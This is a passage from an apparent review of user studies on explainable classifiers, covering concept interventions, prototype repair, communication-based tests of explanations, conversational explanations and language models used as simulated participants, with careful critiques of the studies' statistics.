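Changing a concept changed the label in only 14 of the clinicians' 93 interventions and 29 of the players' 243. People made many of these interventions to see what would happen rather than to correct a concept, and then moved the sliders back. But even when the clinicians' changes made the concepts more accurate, the model's label generally didn't improve. In blackjack, interventions improved only the less accurate model's labels. The more accurate model had almost no wrong concepts to correct, so most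 changes could only make it worse.

Furby and colleagues conclude that people and CBMs rely on different concepts, and they cite Barker and colleagues' result as support. This seems plausible, but the skin model may also have responded poorly to correct values, as some of Koh and colleagues' models did. Concept leakage could contribute too, because overwriting a score also removes any extra information it carried about the label.

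The findings on agreement are harder to interpret. Furby and colleagues use agreement as a measure of trust. When players intervened, they agreed with the model's original move 76.7% of the time and with its final move 83.3% of the time, a significant increase (p = .041). However, agreement would also rise if players adjusted the sliders until the model recommended the move they already wanted, even if they trusted it no more.

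Clinicians agreed with the original label for 65.6% of the photographs on which they intervened and 81.8% of the others. Furby and colleagues consider the lower rate more appropriate because it is closer to the model's 70% accuracy. But rejecting 30% of the labels at random would produce exactly 70% agreement, and clinicians probably intervened when they already doubted the label.

Players rated the explanations about the same whichever display they saw. On a standard questionnaire, the average ratings of all eight groups fell between 0.71 and 0.78 out of 1. Players who saw only the better model's label, with no explanation, gave an average rating of 0.74.

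### Two larger studies with four conditions

Bogani and colleagues criticise the blackjack study for its small groups, its unusual task and its sliders, which let players give intermediate values to facts that are either true or false. In their two studies, with 705 participants in total, people could only switch concepts on or off. One group had no AI, another saw the AI's label, a third saw the label and the concepts, and a fourth could also change the concepts.

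In the first study, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. The concepts included "time pressure" and "operational tone", which are a matter of judgement. Two of the researchers independently annotated the emails and agreed on 74% of the concept values. In the second study, 342 people distinguished Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows using concepts such as "white throat" and "striped chest". The annotators agreed on these concepts 90% of the time. The researchers chose only photographs that showed all the relevant parts of the bird.

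Every participant judged ten items without feedback. The model labelled eight correctly and two incorrectly, so a participant who accepted every label would score 80%. The table shows the percentage of correct answers among all participants the researchers analysed.

| Condition | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 76 | 73 |
| Label only | 81 | 79 |
| Label and concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Label and concepts that people could change | 83 | 83 |

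For emails, all three groups with AI did significantly better than the group without it, and they didn't differ significantly from each other. For birds, both concept groups did significantly better than the group without AI, but the label-only group did not (p = .512). Neither the group with fixed concepts (p = 1) nor the group with interactive ones (p = .637) did significantly better than the label-only group, so the bird results don't show that concepts help more than a label alone.

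These results don't rule out a useful benefit. For birds, the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were about 1.4 times as high with interactive concepts as with the label alone. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published figures without correcting for multiple comparisons, is about 0.9 to 2.1.

The clearest benefit of concepts over labels appeared on emails that the model got wrong. People who saw only the label judged about 55% of these emails correctly, and people who also saw fixed concepts judged about 68% correctly (p = .047). The concepts seem to have undone harm from the label, since people without AI did about as well on these emails as people with concepts. But the evidence is weak. Each participant saw only two such emails, from a pool of six. The interactive group saw the same concepts and did not do significantly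 better than the label-only group, and fixed concepts did not protect people from the model's errors in the bird study.

The email benefit would also shrink in normal use, because the model labels 92.3% of its test emails correctly, compared with 80% of the emails in the study. If people followed correct labels and rejected wrong ones at the same rates as in the study, they would score about 85% with or without concepts, well below the model alone.

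The bird study also lost far more participants from some groups than from others. Of the 551 people recruited, 196 failed an attention check: 130 in the group without AI, 38 who saw only the label, 19 who saw fixed concepts and 9 who saw interactive ones. If the people who failed were careless, removing them would have raised scores most in the no-AI and label-only groups, and the table would understate the benefit of concepts. Bogani and colleagues suggest that people without AI instead overlooked the instructions because they weren't used to finding text on the screen. After the first 400 participants, the researchers stopped assigning people at random and filled the groups that were short. Analysing only the first 400 gave the same results.

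### Excluding people who never intervened

In the email study, 31 of the 87 participants who could change the classifier's concepts never did, nor did 30 of 86 (35%) in the bird study. When Bogani and colleagues excluded these 30 people, the interactive group's accuracy in the bird study rose from 83% to 86%, which was significantly higher than the label-only group's 79% (p = .049). From this comparison, they conclude that interactive CBMs can outperform a model that shows only its label.

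People choose whether to intervene, which creates a self-selection problem because those who do are probably more careful or more interested in the task. The label-only group must also contain careless people, but researchers can't identify and remove them because they had no concepts to ignore.

Excluding people who never change a concept can make changing concepts appear to help when it doesn't. Suppose changing concepts has no effect on accuracy, and in each group a third of people are careless and get 73% right, while the rest are careful and get 85% right. Both groups average 81%. If only the careful people change concepts, excluding the others from the group that could make changes raises its average to 85%, while the other group stays at 81%.

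Bogani and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but argue that self-selection is unlikely to explain the whole result because the same exclusion did not produce a comparable improvement in the email study. Their supplementary tables weaken this argument. Before the exclusion, the odds of judging an email correctly were 1.65 times as high with interactive concepts as without AI. After it, they were 2.04 times as high, so the ratio rose by 24%. For birds, the ratio rose by 36%, from 1.98 to 2.69, which is not a large difference from the email study. Carefulness may also matter more when people inspect an unfamiliar bird than when they read an email, so self-selection could have a bigger effect in the bird study.

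Another result in the tables supports the researchers better. Among people who intervened at least once, the odds of classifying a bird correctly were 2.89 times as high on photographs where they changed a concept as on photographs where they didn't. There was no such advantage for emails. The bird analysis allows for differences between people and between photographs, so a general difference in carefulness can't easily explain the result. But people choose where to intervene, and someone who can see that the model has missed a striped chest may already know which sparrow it is.

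The fairest way to isolate the effect of intervening is to compare everyone who had interactive concepts with everyone who had fixed ones, because both groups saw the same information. If the option to change concepts has no effect on people who never use it, the whole difference between the groups comes from the 65% who did:

(83 − 82) / 0.65 ≈ 1.5 points

This estimate is rough because it comes from rounded percentages. Even after the exclusion, the interactive group did not do significantly better than the group with fixed concepts (p = .710). The studies therefore provide little evidence that changing concepts helps people more than only seeing them.

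A future study could avoid self-selection by requiring every participant to mark which features they see in the bird. Only one randomly chosen group would see the label that the model recomputes from their answers. Comparing the groups would also show whether seeing the recomputed label helps more than checking the features alone.

People were more likely to change wrong concept values than correct ones. They changed 33% of the wrong values and 5% of the correct ones for birds, and 22% of the wrong values and 9% of the correct ones for emails. But they left two-thirds of the wrong bird values and more than three-quarters of the wrong email values unchanged, whereas the software in Koh and colleagues' test corrected every concept it checked.

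### Confidence and trust

Interactive concepts made people more confident about birds than they were without AI, with a median rating of 4 instead of 3 on a scale from 0 to 6. They were not significantly more confident than people who saw only the label. For emails, confidence didn't differ between the groups.

Average trust in the model didn't differ significantly between the three AI groups in either study. After Bogani and colleagues removed the people who never intervened, answers differed on one of the eight questions. People who had changed concepts agreed less than the label-only group that the system could outperform a novice, with medians of 3.5 against 4 for emails and 4 against 5 for birds. The same question stood out in both studies, so the difference is probably not just chance. But it could be self-selection again, since people who doubt a model have more reason to change its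 concepts. Lower trust may also be justified when someone has just seen the model make mistakes.

Wrong concepts could also lead people to reject a correct label. In an exploratory analysis of the bird study, people who couldn't change the concepts tended to follow correct labels less often when more of the concepts were wrong. People who could change them didn't show this tendency, and the difference between the groups was significant (p = .042). Being able to correct a wrong concept may thus stop people from dismissing the whole prediction, which would help even when the label doesn't change. Each photograph had at most two wrong concepts, so the study provides little evidence about models that make many such errors.

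### Steering where the classifier looks

Users can also correct a classifier that has no named concepts by telling it which parts of the image to use. In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always...* (2024), Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues added this option to CHM-Corr, the bird classifier that compares patches with training photographs. Users selected patches on a 7 × 7 grid, and the classifier gave a new label and new matches. Users could repeat this before deciding whether the original label was right.

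Eighteen people, mostly graduate students in machine learning, made 1,400 decisions. In about half of them, the original label was wrong. People were right 73.57% of the time with steering and 72.68% with fixed explanations. Steering made little difference whether the original label was right (86.79% with steering, 85.21% without) or wrong (59.39% with, 60.13% without). Treating the 70 batches of 20 decisions as independent gives a 95% confidence interval for the effect of steering from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 6, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

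What happened to the label after steering had more influence on people's decisions:

| Original label | After steering | Correct decisions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Stayed the same | 90.80 |
| Right | Changed to a wrong label | 75.21 |
| Wrong | Stayed the same | 52.55 |
| Wrong | Changed to another wrong label | 62.11 |
| Wrong | Changed to the right label | 65.43 |

People seem to have taken a stable label as a sign that the label was correct. This helped when it was, but when a wrong label stayed the same despite their attempts to change it, they did little better than guessing. Even when steering produced the right label, they accepted the original wrong one about a third of the time. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the birds in CUB are usually large and centred, so the classifier already uses roughly the right part of the image. Steering might help more with cluttered scenes.

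### Removing prototypes or concepts to repair a model

Interventions and steering change one prediction at a time, whereas a repair changes the model itself, for instance by deleting a prototype that shows a patch of sky. In ProtoPNet, this removes the prototype's term from the score of every species, so one deletion can improve or worsen thousands of later predictions. A repair study should therefore measure the model's accuracy on new images before and after people edit it. It should also compare people's edits with random deletions, which might help by accident, and with an algorithm's edits, which might be better than people's.

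Furby and colleagues describe an experiment by Yuksekgonul and colleagues in which people looked at images and a CBM-like model's predictions, then chose which concepts to delete from the model. The test images differed from the training images, for example because concepts that appeared together in training no longer did in testing. People's deletions improved the model more than random deletions did, and almost as much as further training or an algorithm's deletions. Another group later repeated the study.

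This result is better than most of the intervention results, and the task was probably easier. People only had to recognise that a concept was irrelevant to the class, not supply a correct value for each image. The change in the data also gave the model a fault that deleting concepts could fix.

There is less evidence that people gain from correcting prototypes. Bogani and colleagues cite work by Bontempelli and colleagues (2023) and Michalski and colleagues (2025) in which users revise faulty prototypes, but they note that most user studies of concept-based explanations don't measure how well people and the model perform together. Koh and colleagues modified CUB for another purpose, but their version would suit a test of prototype repair. They pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then switched the backgrounds for testing. An ordinary network misclassified 62.7%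 of the birds, and even the CBMs misclassified about 48–50%. Participants could find and delete prototypes that match the background, and the model's accuracy on the switched images would show whether they had chosen well.

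## Testing how well an explanation communicates to its receiver

When people correct a concept or delete a prototype, they give the classifier information. An explanation gives people information from the classifier, so researchers can test it like any other message, by checking what the receiver has understood.

Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, built a test on this idea. A classifier C labels an input x. An explainer E, which may be part of the classifier or a separate post-hoc method, produces a message, in their main experiments a handful of words from a text. A receiver L, either a person or another model, gets the message and names the label that C produced. The communication success rate (CSR) is the share of N inputs for which the receiver gets this right:

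CSR = (1/N) · Σ_n [C(x_n) = L(E(x_n, C(x_n)))]

The square bracket equals 1 when the two labels match and 0 when they don't. This is forward simulation with the input hidden.

Suppose a receiver recovers 85 of 100 outputs, a CSR of 85%. If the classifier put 60 of the 100 inputs in its commonest class, a receiver who always named that class would recover 60 without reading anything. The messages therefore added 25 correct answers out of a possible 40:

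(85 − 60) / (100 − 60) = 0.625

They closed 62.5% of the gap between guessing and perfect communication. If the most common class had covered 80 inputs, the same 85% accuracy would have closed only 25% of the gap.

The right baseline also depends on what else the receiver sees. In one task, the classifier had to decide whether the second sentence of a pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The receiver saw the second sentence in full, along with a message containing words from the first. A model that saw only the second sentence recovered about 74% of the classifier's outputs. Adding four random words raised this to 75.8%, while adding four words chosen by a post-hoc method called erasure raised it to 77.9%, closing only about 15% of the gap between 74% and 100%.

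Messages can also be too long. As Treviso and Martins added words, the communication success rate (CSR) rose and then fell. A receiver given the whole text can't tell which words mattered to the classifier, so it labels the text in its own way. Treviso and Martins kept the model receiver simple because a more capable one might do well even with bad explanations.

### Built-in and post-hoc word selections

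The classifiers in these experiments used attention, weights that determine how much each word contributes to the label. Ordinary attention gives every word some weight. Two sparse versions, 1.5-entmax and sparsemax, can give a word a weight of exactly zero, and the words with non-zero weights form a built-in explanation. The post-hoc methods instead picked a fixed number of words: those with the highest attention weights, those to which the output was most sensitive (gradient), or those with the most attention at each step as the method deleted words one by one (erasure).

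Some classifiers are easier to reproduce than others, so the CSR can only be used to compare explanations of the same classifier. The table shows the percentage CSR for 200 film reviews labelled positive or negative and 200 sentence pairs. Two people judged each set from a shuffled cloud of words.

| Classifier | Word selection | Reviews, model | Reviews, people | Pairs, model | Pairs, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
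| Ordinary attention | Gradient | 84.50 | 73.50 | 72.50 | 65.75 |
| Ordinary attention | Erasure | 94.00 | 89.25 | 73.50 | 72.50 |
| Ordinary attention | Highest weights | 93.00 | 89.25 | 76.50 | 72.00 |
| 1.5-entmax | Highest weights | 92.50 | 89.25 | 81.50 | 70.00 |
| 1.5-entmax | Built-in | 92.50 | 86.50 | 77.00 | 75.25 |
| Sparsemax | Highest weights | 89.50 | 89.00 | 88.00 | 68.25 |
| Sparsemax | Built-in | 92.50 | 87.75 | 82.00 | 72.25 |

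The built-in selections had no clear advantage. On reviews, people did slightly worse with them, although they saw 27 words (1.5-entmax) or 13 (sparsemax) instead of five. On sentence pairs, people did slightly better, but with 13 or 8 words instead of four. The first sentence of each pair averages only about 14 words, so 1.5-entmax selected nearly all of it. With two people per dataset, differences this small are weak evidence. The gradient method's result on reviews is more convincing, because it was about 16 points behind the others.

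In Treviso and Martins's classifiers, the network processes the whole text in both directions before it applies attention, so each word's representation already contains information about the neighbouring words. A word with zero weight can therefore still affect the label through its neighbours. Treviso and Martins consider the built-in selections more faithful by construction, which is only partly true of these classifiers.

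They also compared these selections with words that people had highlighted to justify the correct answers for sentence pairs. Receivers named the true label 83.25% of the time from the human highlights, which averaged 2.8 words, 83.50% of the time from words selected by erasure, and 87.00% and 85.00% of the time from the two built-in selections. The model-selected words were about as informative about the right answer, though there were more of them. The human highlights don't explain the classifier, so the comparison can't show whether people would explain it better than the models do. The highlights also exclude pairs whose answer is "neither", which probably made the true label easier to name from them.

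For sentence pairs, people's answers matched the true label more often than they matched the classifier's output with every model-selected message (83.50% against 72.50% for erasure), so people were evidently solving the task themselves. For reviews, their answers matched the classifier's output more often, which suggests that the selected words conveyed that output.

### Private codes

Researchers can also train the explainer and a model receiver together to raise the CSR, but the pair can then learn a code that people don't understand. Suppose the explainer learns to send "the" for every positive review and "of" for every negative one, and the receiver learns what each word stands for. The CSR is then 100%, but a person who reads "of" learns nothing about the review or the classifier and would guess the label correctly half the time.

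Treviso and Martins took several precautions against such codes when they trained an explainer for the ordinary classifier. They banned 127 common function words. They also hid the classifier's output from the explainer most of the time, so that it had to choose words without knowing which label to signal. An extra training term penalised the explainer unless it could approximate the classifier's internal representation of the text. Finally, they measured the entropy of the chosen words, which is low when the same few words keep recurring.

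| How often the explainer saw the output | Reviews, CSR (%) | Reviews, entropy | Pairs, CSR (%) | Pairs, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 93.04 | 6.16 | 80.74 | 9.81 |
| 20% of the time | 98.52 | 6.05 | 93.44 | 9.81 |
| 50% of the time | 99.68 | 5.63 | 95.81 | 9.45 |
| Always | 99.92 | 3.72 | 97.49 | 9.01 |

On reviews, the explainer that always saw the output had an entropy of 3.72 bits, the same as 13 equally common words would produce, so it came close to using a code. Treviso and Martins chose the 20% setting, whose entropy was equivalent to about 66 words. The post-hoc methods had entropies above 9 bits, equivalent to more than 600 words.

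They then gave the messages to people. On reviews, people recovered 96.75% of the outputs from fewer than three words on average. On sentence pairs, the model receiver recovered 93.50% and people only 58.00%. People also marked themselves unsure on 65% of the sentence-pair messages, compared with 25% for erasure. Yet the sentence-pair messages had passed the entropy check, with words as varied as those of the other methods. The precautions had prevented the crudest codes, but only the test with people showed that these messages were still hard to understand.

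A model receiver trains on thousands of messages paired with the classifier's outputs, so it can learn any regularity in them, even one unrelated to the words' meanings. The people in this experiment could use only the ordinary meanings. The two kinds of receiver can rank explanations differently. On sentence pairs, for both sparse classifiers, the model did better with the four highest-weighted words, while people did better with the built-in selection.

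A message can communicate the classifier's output well to people and still give them a misleading idea of the reasons for it. One reviewer wrote that a film was "not too bad" but very slow, and the classifier labelled the review negative. The jointly trained explainer sent "nothing bad slow okay highly". "Bad" helps a reader guess the label, but the reviewer had used the word to soften the criticism.

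### Classifiers trained through communication

Communication can also be part of how a classifier reaches its label. Alaniz and Akata (2019), in *Explainable Observer-Classifier for Explainable Binary Decisions*, trained two networks to label photographs together. One network, the observer, processes the photograph. The other, the classifier, never receives it and has to ask about it:

1. The classifier selects an attribute, such as stripes.
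2. The observer returns 1 if it detects the attribute and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The classifier updates its probability for every class and selects another attribute, until it is confident enough or reaches a limit on the number of questions.

The label depends on the photograph only through these answers, so the sequence of questions and answers fully explains the classifier's part of the decision, but not how the observer arrived at each answer.

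Training minimises two kinds of error, averaged over the T questions:

loss = (1/T) · Σ_t (label error_t + λ · attribute error_t)

The first term rewards the pair for reaching the right class in few questions. The second penalises answers that differ from human labels for the attribute. If λ is 0, the networks can invent their own attributes, so question 17, for example, might have a meaning the networks share but that nobody can name. The table shows how much requiring named attributes reduced performance.

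| Classifier | Animals, accuracy (%) | Objects, accuracy (%) | CUB birds, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 96.04 | 88.78 | 80.12 |
| Questions without names (λ = 0) | 95.34 | 82.59 | 70.55 |
| Questions with names (λ = 0.25) | 89.78 | 76.69 | 44.68 |
| Standard decision tree with names | 73.92 | 59.90 | 4.87 |

Including names lowers accuracy by about 6 points on animals and objects and 26 points on birds, so developers who judge such a system by accuracy alone will be tempted to leave them out.

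Alaniz and Akata suggest that users could identify wrong labels by noticing wrong answers. In one example, the observer answered that a white tiger had no stripes, and the classifier chose "lion". Someone looking at the photograph could catch that error. They also report that answers on animals agreed with the human labels 97.2% of the time when the final label was right and 84.0% when it was wrong. Some drop is expected, because the human labels describe the true class and the answers alone determine the final label, so a misclassified photograph will usually have some answers that don't fit its true class. On birds, where users most need help, agreement fell only from 75.3% to 71.5%. An error-detection study could test whether people would notice the wrong answers.

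### Explanations adapted to the listener

A doctor may understand a message that means nothing to a patient. *Aligning Explanations with Human Communication* (Teneggi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents a way to train explanations for a particular receiver, called the listener. The classifier stays fixed, so the method is post-hoc. A second network, the speaker, turns the classifier's internal features for an image into a short list of claims, such as "yellow belly (yes)". The listener gets only this list and has to name the class the classifier predicted.

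For each image, the speaker produces four candidate lists. The training procedure scores them, adjusts the speaker towards the better ones, retrains the listener on the new lists and starts again. The score combines truth and usefulness:

fidelity = (correct claims that a feature is present + 0.4 × correct claims that one is absent) / number of claims

score = fidelity + 0.2 × P

Here P is the probability that the listener gives to the predicted class. Suppose two lists each contain six correct claims about features that are present. If the listener gives that class a probability of 0.1 after the first list and 0.9 after the second, the lists score 1.02 and 1.18, so training favours the second. Replacing one of its six claims with a false one would lower the score by 0.17, nearly as much as the 0.20 that a perfect listener can add.

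This penalty discourages meaningless codes, because they would contain many false claims, but it doesn't entirely remove the tendency toward them. The lists for birds of one species became more alike than the birds' annotated features are, and the claims about absent features hardly varied. Fidelity here means only that a claim is true of the image. The speaker may mention a yellow belly that played no part in the classifier's decision, so these lists aren't faithful explanations in the sense of Jacovi and Goldberg.

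With six claims per bird from the new method, the model listener picked the predicted species out of 200 52.8% of the time. The rate was 13.5% with a speaker trained only for truth and 26.2% with V-IP, a method that builds an interpretable classifier from the most informative claims. V-IP did better than the new method when the lists of claims were longer.

Teneggi and colleagues also simulated listeners with preferences. They set one to prefer everyday words to clinical terms in explanations of chest X-rays, and another to prefer claims only about a bird's head, colours and patterns, because bills, tails and body shapes may be harder for people to judge. They tested the bird explanations on 40 people, who first studied two photographs of each of five species, named Bird A to Bird E, and passed three quizzes. Each person then identified 20 birds from lists of claims, using a picture guide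 but without seeing the bird itself. Random guessing would identify 20% of the birds correctly on average.

Lists trained only for truth could leave people worse off than having no list. One such list for the American goldfinch made six claims, including "black eye" and "solid belly", but didn't mention yellow, and people identified the bird 6% of the time. Training with a listener improved people's accuracy overall, most when the lists covered only the preferred topics. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from people and from the model listeners for three of the species.

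| Species | All topics, model | All topics, people | Preferred topics, model | Preferred topics, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American goldfinch | 100 | 52 | 96 | 79 |
| Wilson's warbler | 83 | 60 | 96 | 36 |
| Black-and-white warbler | 100 | 71 | 87 | 94 |

For all three species, the type of list that was better for the model was worse for people. Each human figure rests on only about 32 answers, but the gaps are large. The model also had 200 species to choose from, while people had five. People confused Wilson's warbler with other birds when the lists didn't mention its bill, a topic the researchers had expected people to find difficult. The training method can use preferences collected from real people, which might have avoided this problem.

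Teneggi and colleagues conclude that when a model listener is accurate, people will be too. The overall improvement partly supports this, but they had picked five species on which the model listeners did especially well, so the study can't show whether people would also struggle where the model does. The reversals in the table also cast doubt on whether developers can use a model listener to choose between two good explanations.

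### Discussing an explanation

Unlike a fixed list of claims, a person can answer questions about whatever the reader doesn't understand. *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2023) measured how much this helps. Its 120 participants saw heatmaps from GradCAM or LIME and tried to pick the most accurate of three image classifiers whose predictions were identical. Half then spent about 15 minutes in a text chat with a human expert, whom they believed to be an AI system. The other half reread the written material for 15 minutes. Everyone then repeated the test.

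| Heatmap | Group | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Discussion | 38 | 53 |
| LIME | Reading | 37 | 40 |
| GradCAM | Discussion | 82 | 92 |
| GradCAM | Reading | 81 | 79 |

Guessing would give 33%, so at first people could hardly use the LIME heatmaps. With both explanation methods, discussion improved scores by 12 points more than reading did, a statistically significant difference. Trust in the explanation method rose by about 0.8 points on a 7-point scale after a discussion but hardly changed after reading.

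The experiment doesn't isolate the value of conversation, because the discussion group also got information that the readers never saw. Many of the group's 397 questions were about the basics of machine learning or how the heatmaps work. A third group could have read the transcript of somebody else's discussion. If that group had improved as much as the discussion group, a better manual would help people as much as a conversation, with less effort.

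In 2025 some of the same researchers replaced the expert with a program. *Conversational Explanations* describes EMCEE, which they made by training the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5 on conversations it had generated. A filter removed answers that looked false, although it judged only 79.5% of test statements correctly. Sixty people either discussed heatmaps with EMCEE, discussed them with the original LLaVA-1.5, or reread the material. Averaged over four kinds of heatmap, accuracy on the same sort of test rose by 21 points with EMCEE, 8 points with LLaVA-1.5 and 2 points with reading. Each combination of group and heatmap had only five people, so the average is more reliable than any single comparison.

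Three annotators later checked 30 of EMCEE's answers and rated about 83% as factually correct, compared with 72% for LLaVA-1.5. People who had talked to EMCEE trusted the heatmaps more than before, even though roughly one answer in six may have been wrong. LLaVA-1.5 is far behind current models, which should make fewer mistakes. But even a more accurate model's explanation of a heatmap can't be more faithful to the classifier than the heatmap is. Neither experiment included prototypes or concepts, so the benefit for self-explainable classifiers is untested.

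### Language models that explain their own answers

A language model that labels a text and gives its reasons in the same reply resembles a self-explainable classifier, but it doesn't necessarily compute the label from those reasons the way a CBM computes its label from concept scores. Reasons written after the label can't have influenced it. If the reasons come first, as in chain-of-thought reasoning, they can influence the label, but the model still has the whole input and doesn't have to rely on them alone. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* warns that such text can be readable and persuasive without matching the model's decision process, and may give people unjustified confidence.

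Counterfactual simulation is one way to test the text of an explanation. Suppose a language model is given a description of a bird, answers "woodpecker", and cites the red crown as its reason. Readers can predict its answer if the description is changed to say the crown is brown, and the researcher can run the model on the changed description to check their predictions.

In an imaginary test with 100 edited descriptions, the explanations allow readers to make a prediction for 60, and 45 of these predictions are right. The readers are therefore right in 75% of the cases where the explanations imply an answer, and have no guidance in the other 40. Both figures matter because a vague explanation can avoid being wrong by implying very little. A second group should predict the answers to the same 60 descriptions without explanations. If it also gets 75% right, the explanations added nothing. A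 wrong prediction doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful, because the reader may have misunderstood it.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) examined how people use such text when they can also check the facts. In this fact-checking experiment, 208 participants saw a language model's verdict and certainty, either alone or with an explanation of one of them. Each participant judged the verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites and could click to open two documents about each claim.

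In a pilot, people had concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI. Warren and colleagues therefore set a limit of five minutes per claim and asked participants whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research, instead of whether the claim was true. Participants in all three groups still overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. Those who had an explanation used the documents less often, but went back to them when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. They found explanations most helpful when the AI was right or very certain. The more people trusted the AI, the more they tended to rely on its explanations rather than the documents.

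These findings suggest that people partly rely on a written explanation instead of checking the evidence. This saves time when the explanation is sound, but it is risky when a fluent explanation supports a wrong verdict, because readers go back to the evidence only if they notice a flaw. People calling an explanation useful is also weak evidence that it improves their decisions, as the study of radiologists by Gallée and colleagues showed. Written explanations have not always helped when researchers compared performance with that of a group without explanations. For example, the machine-written lessons that Ai and colleagues tested in 2025 did no better than practice alone.

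The experiment by Warren and colleagues tests the usefulness of the explanations, not their faithfulness. The researchers edited the explanations lightly and made every explanation of a verdict begin with a statement that it listed the parts of the evidence with the most impact on that verdict. Participants read this statement although it rested only on the model's own account, since the model had been instructed to justify its answer and given three examples to imitate. Only the explanations of uncertainty were based on a separate step that first identified passages that influenced the model's certainty.

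## Piloting, sizing and analysing the study

All the tests described so far need participants, and a study large enough to give a clear answer is expensive. Researchers usually have more explanation methods and displays than they can afford to test on people, so it makes sense to look for weak ones first.

### Screening with automatic measures

For prototype models, Nauta and Seifert (2023), in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, provide a checklist of twelve properties of a good explanation, all beginning with "co". Software can measure several of them:

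- Correctness is whether the patch on the screen is the region the model responded to.
- Consistency is whether a model retrained from a different random start gives similar explanations.
- Continuity is whether the explanation stays the same when the image changes slightly.
- Compactness is the size of the explanation, for example the number of prototypes a user has to examine.

Other properties on the list, such as relevance to the user, need people.

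Researchers can test correctness with the same kind of deletion test they use for heatmaps, deleting the patches that matter most to a prototype. Nauta and Seifert point out that a prototype of a car tyre will still match the remaining tyres if only one of four is deleted, so the test has to delete them all. Researchers can also add an artefact, such as a yellow square, to the images and check whether it appears among the prototypes.

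*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) implements much of the checklist as software with 22 measures. It found PIP-Net to be the most interpretable and robust of the three models it compared. Yet when Pach and colleagues showed people PIP-Net's prototypes for two species, the participants identified the model's prediction only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

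Automatic measures can rank two models in the opposite order to a human study. Nauta and Seifert describe an experiment in which cropping or rotating a photograph made ProtoPNet detect different prototypes, some from other classes, while ProtoTree's decision path stayed the same. A researcher who screened on this measure would have kept ProtoTree and dropped ProtoPNet, but HIVE's participants did no better than chance at judging ProtoTree's predictions and somewhat better with ProtoPNet's. HIVE's automatic heatmap scores also barely correlated with people's confidence. These measures are good for finding faults that developers can repair, such as a rectangle around the wrong region, but they are a poor way to choose between models.

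### Simulated users

Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, recommend starting from a concrete use, choosing methods and baselines that suit it, and testing them with few resources before running a study with real users. They learned how much a study demands of real users when they worked with fraud analysts at the company Feedzai, who had to take time out of their normal jobs to participate. None of the three post-hoc methods in that study helped the analysts make better decisions than they made with the model's score alone.

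As a low-cost pilot, Chen and Talwalkar propose SimEvals, in which a machine-learning model replaces the participant. The researchers train the model on exactly what a participant would see, together with the right answers, and then measure its accuracy on new cases. In the fraud example, it would receive the transaction, the score and the explanation, and learn to predict whether the transaction was fraudulent. If the model is no more accurate with the explanation than without it, the explanation probably contains little usable information. When the researchers tried this at Feedzai, the results agreed with those of the disappointing human study.

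SimEvals don't imitate how people decide, and Chen and Talwalkar say not to use them in place of user studies. A simulated user, like the model receivers in the communication tests, may exploit patterns that no participant would notice.

### Language models as stand-in participants

A language model needs no training for the task and can read the same instructions as a person. *ConSim* (2025) uses language models in place of people to test concept-based explanations. This only approximates a human study, but it can show which human studies are worth paying for. The best recent evidence on how good the approximation is comes from *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026), which gave 14 models adapted versions of five earlier human studies and checked whether the models' results ranked the explanations in the same order as people's results. A rank correlation of 1 means the same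 order and −1 the reverse.

| Task | Human result | Average correlation | Models with exactly the human order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning a rule | Counterfactuals best, then causal explanations, then none | 0.71 | 8 of 14 |
| Judging incomes | AI with similar examples best, then no AI, then AI with highlighted features | 0.67 | 4 of 14 |
| Improving a classifier | Combined display best, then data, then model | 0.57 | 6 of 14 |
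| Rating film recommendations | An order of six explanations | 0.76 | 0 of 14 |
| Rating advice to rejected loan applicants | Smaller changes more acceptable | 0.51 | not applicable |

These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Three explanations can be ranked in only six orders, and three of those give a correlation of 0.5 or more, so a model that ranked at random would reach 0.5 half the time. Exact agreement is more informative, because only about two of the 14 models would reach it by chance. But the models probably share many tendencies, so their results are not 14 independent confirmations.

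Kenny and colleagues also show when a language model can get the order right despite getting the scores wrong. Suppose people are 83% accurate with explanation A and 79% with B. If the language model scores 5 points too high with A and 8 too high with B, it gets 88% and 87%, which is still the right order. If it scores 10 points too high with B, it gets 89% and the order reverses. The order is safe when the two errors differ by less than the human gap:

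|error_A − error_B| < |83 − 79|

Large effects can therefore show up even when the model imitates people quite poorly, but differences of a few points, which are typical of self-explainable classifiers, may not. Collecting more responses from the model doesn't solve this, because its ranking can be stable and still differ from people's. With 300 responses per study instead of 100, the share of comparisons that matched the model's own full results rose from 93.4% to 96.7%.

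A more capable model isn't necessarily a better stand-in. GPT-5 mini had the highest average correlation (0.88), ahead of GPT-5.5 (0.71) and Claude 4.8 Opus (0.61). On a second version of the income study, which used written biographies, the language models did so well without help that explanations could improve their performance only a little. Kenny and colleagues moved that version to an appendix. None of the five studies involved prototypes or a CBM. When Teneggi and colleagues compared model listeners with people on lists of bird features, the results favoured different lists for models and people for all three species with published figures.

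Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) are more sceptical in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. When they made small wording changes that greatly altered the meaning of questions, language models' answers differed notably from people's. This was true even of CENTAUR, a model trained on responses from psychology experiments. They conclude that researchers must check a language model against people for every new use, which removes much of the saving.

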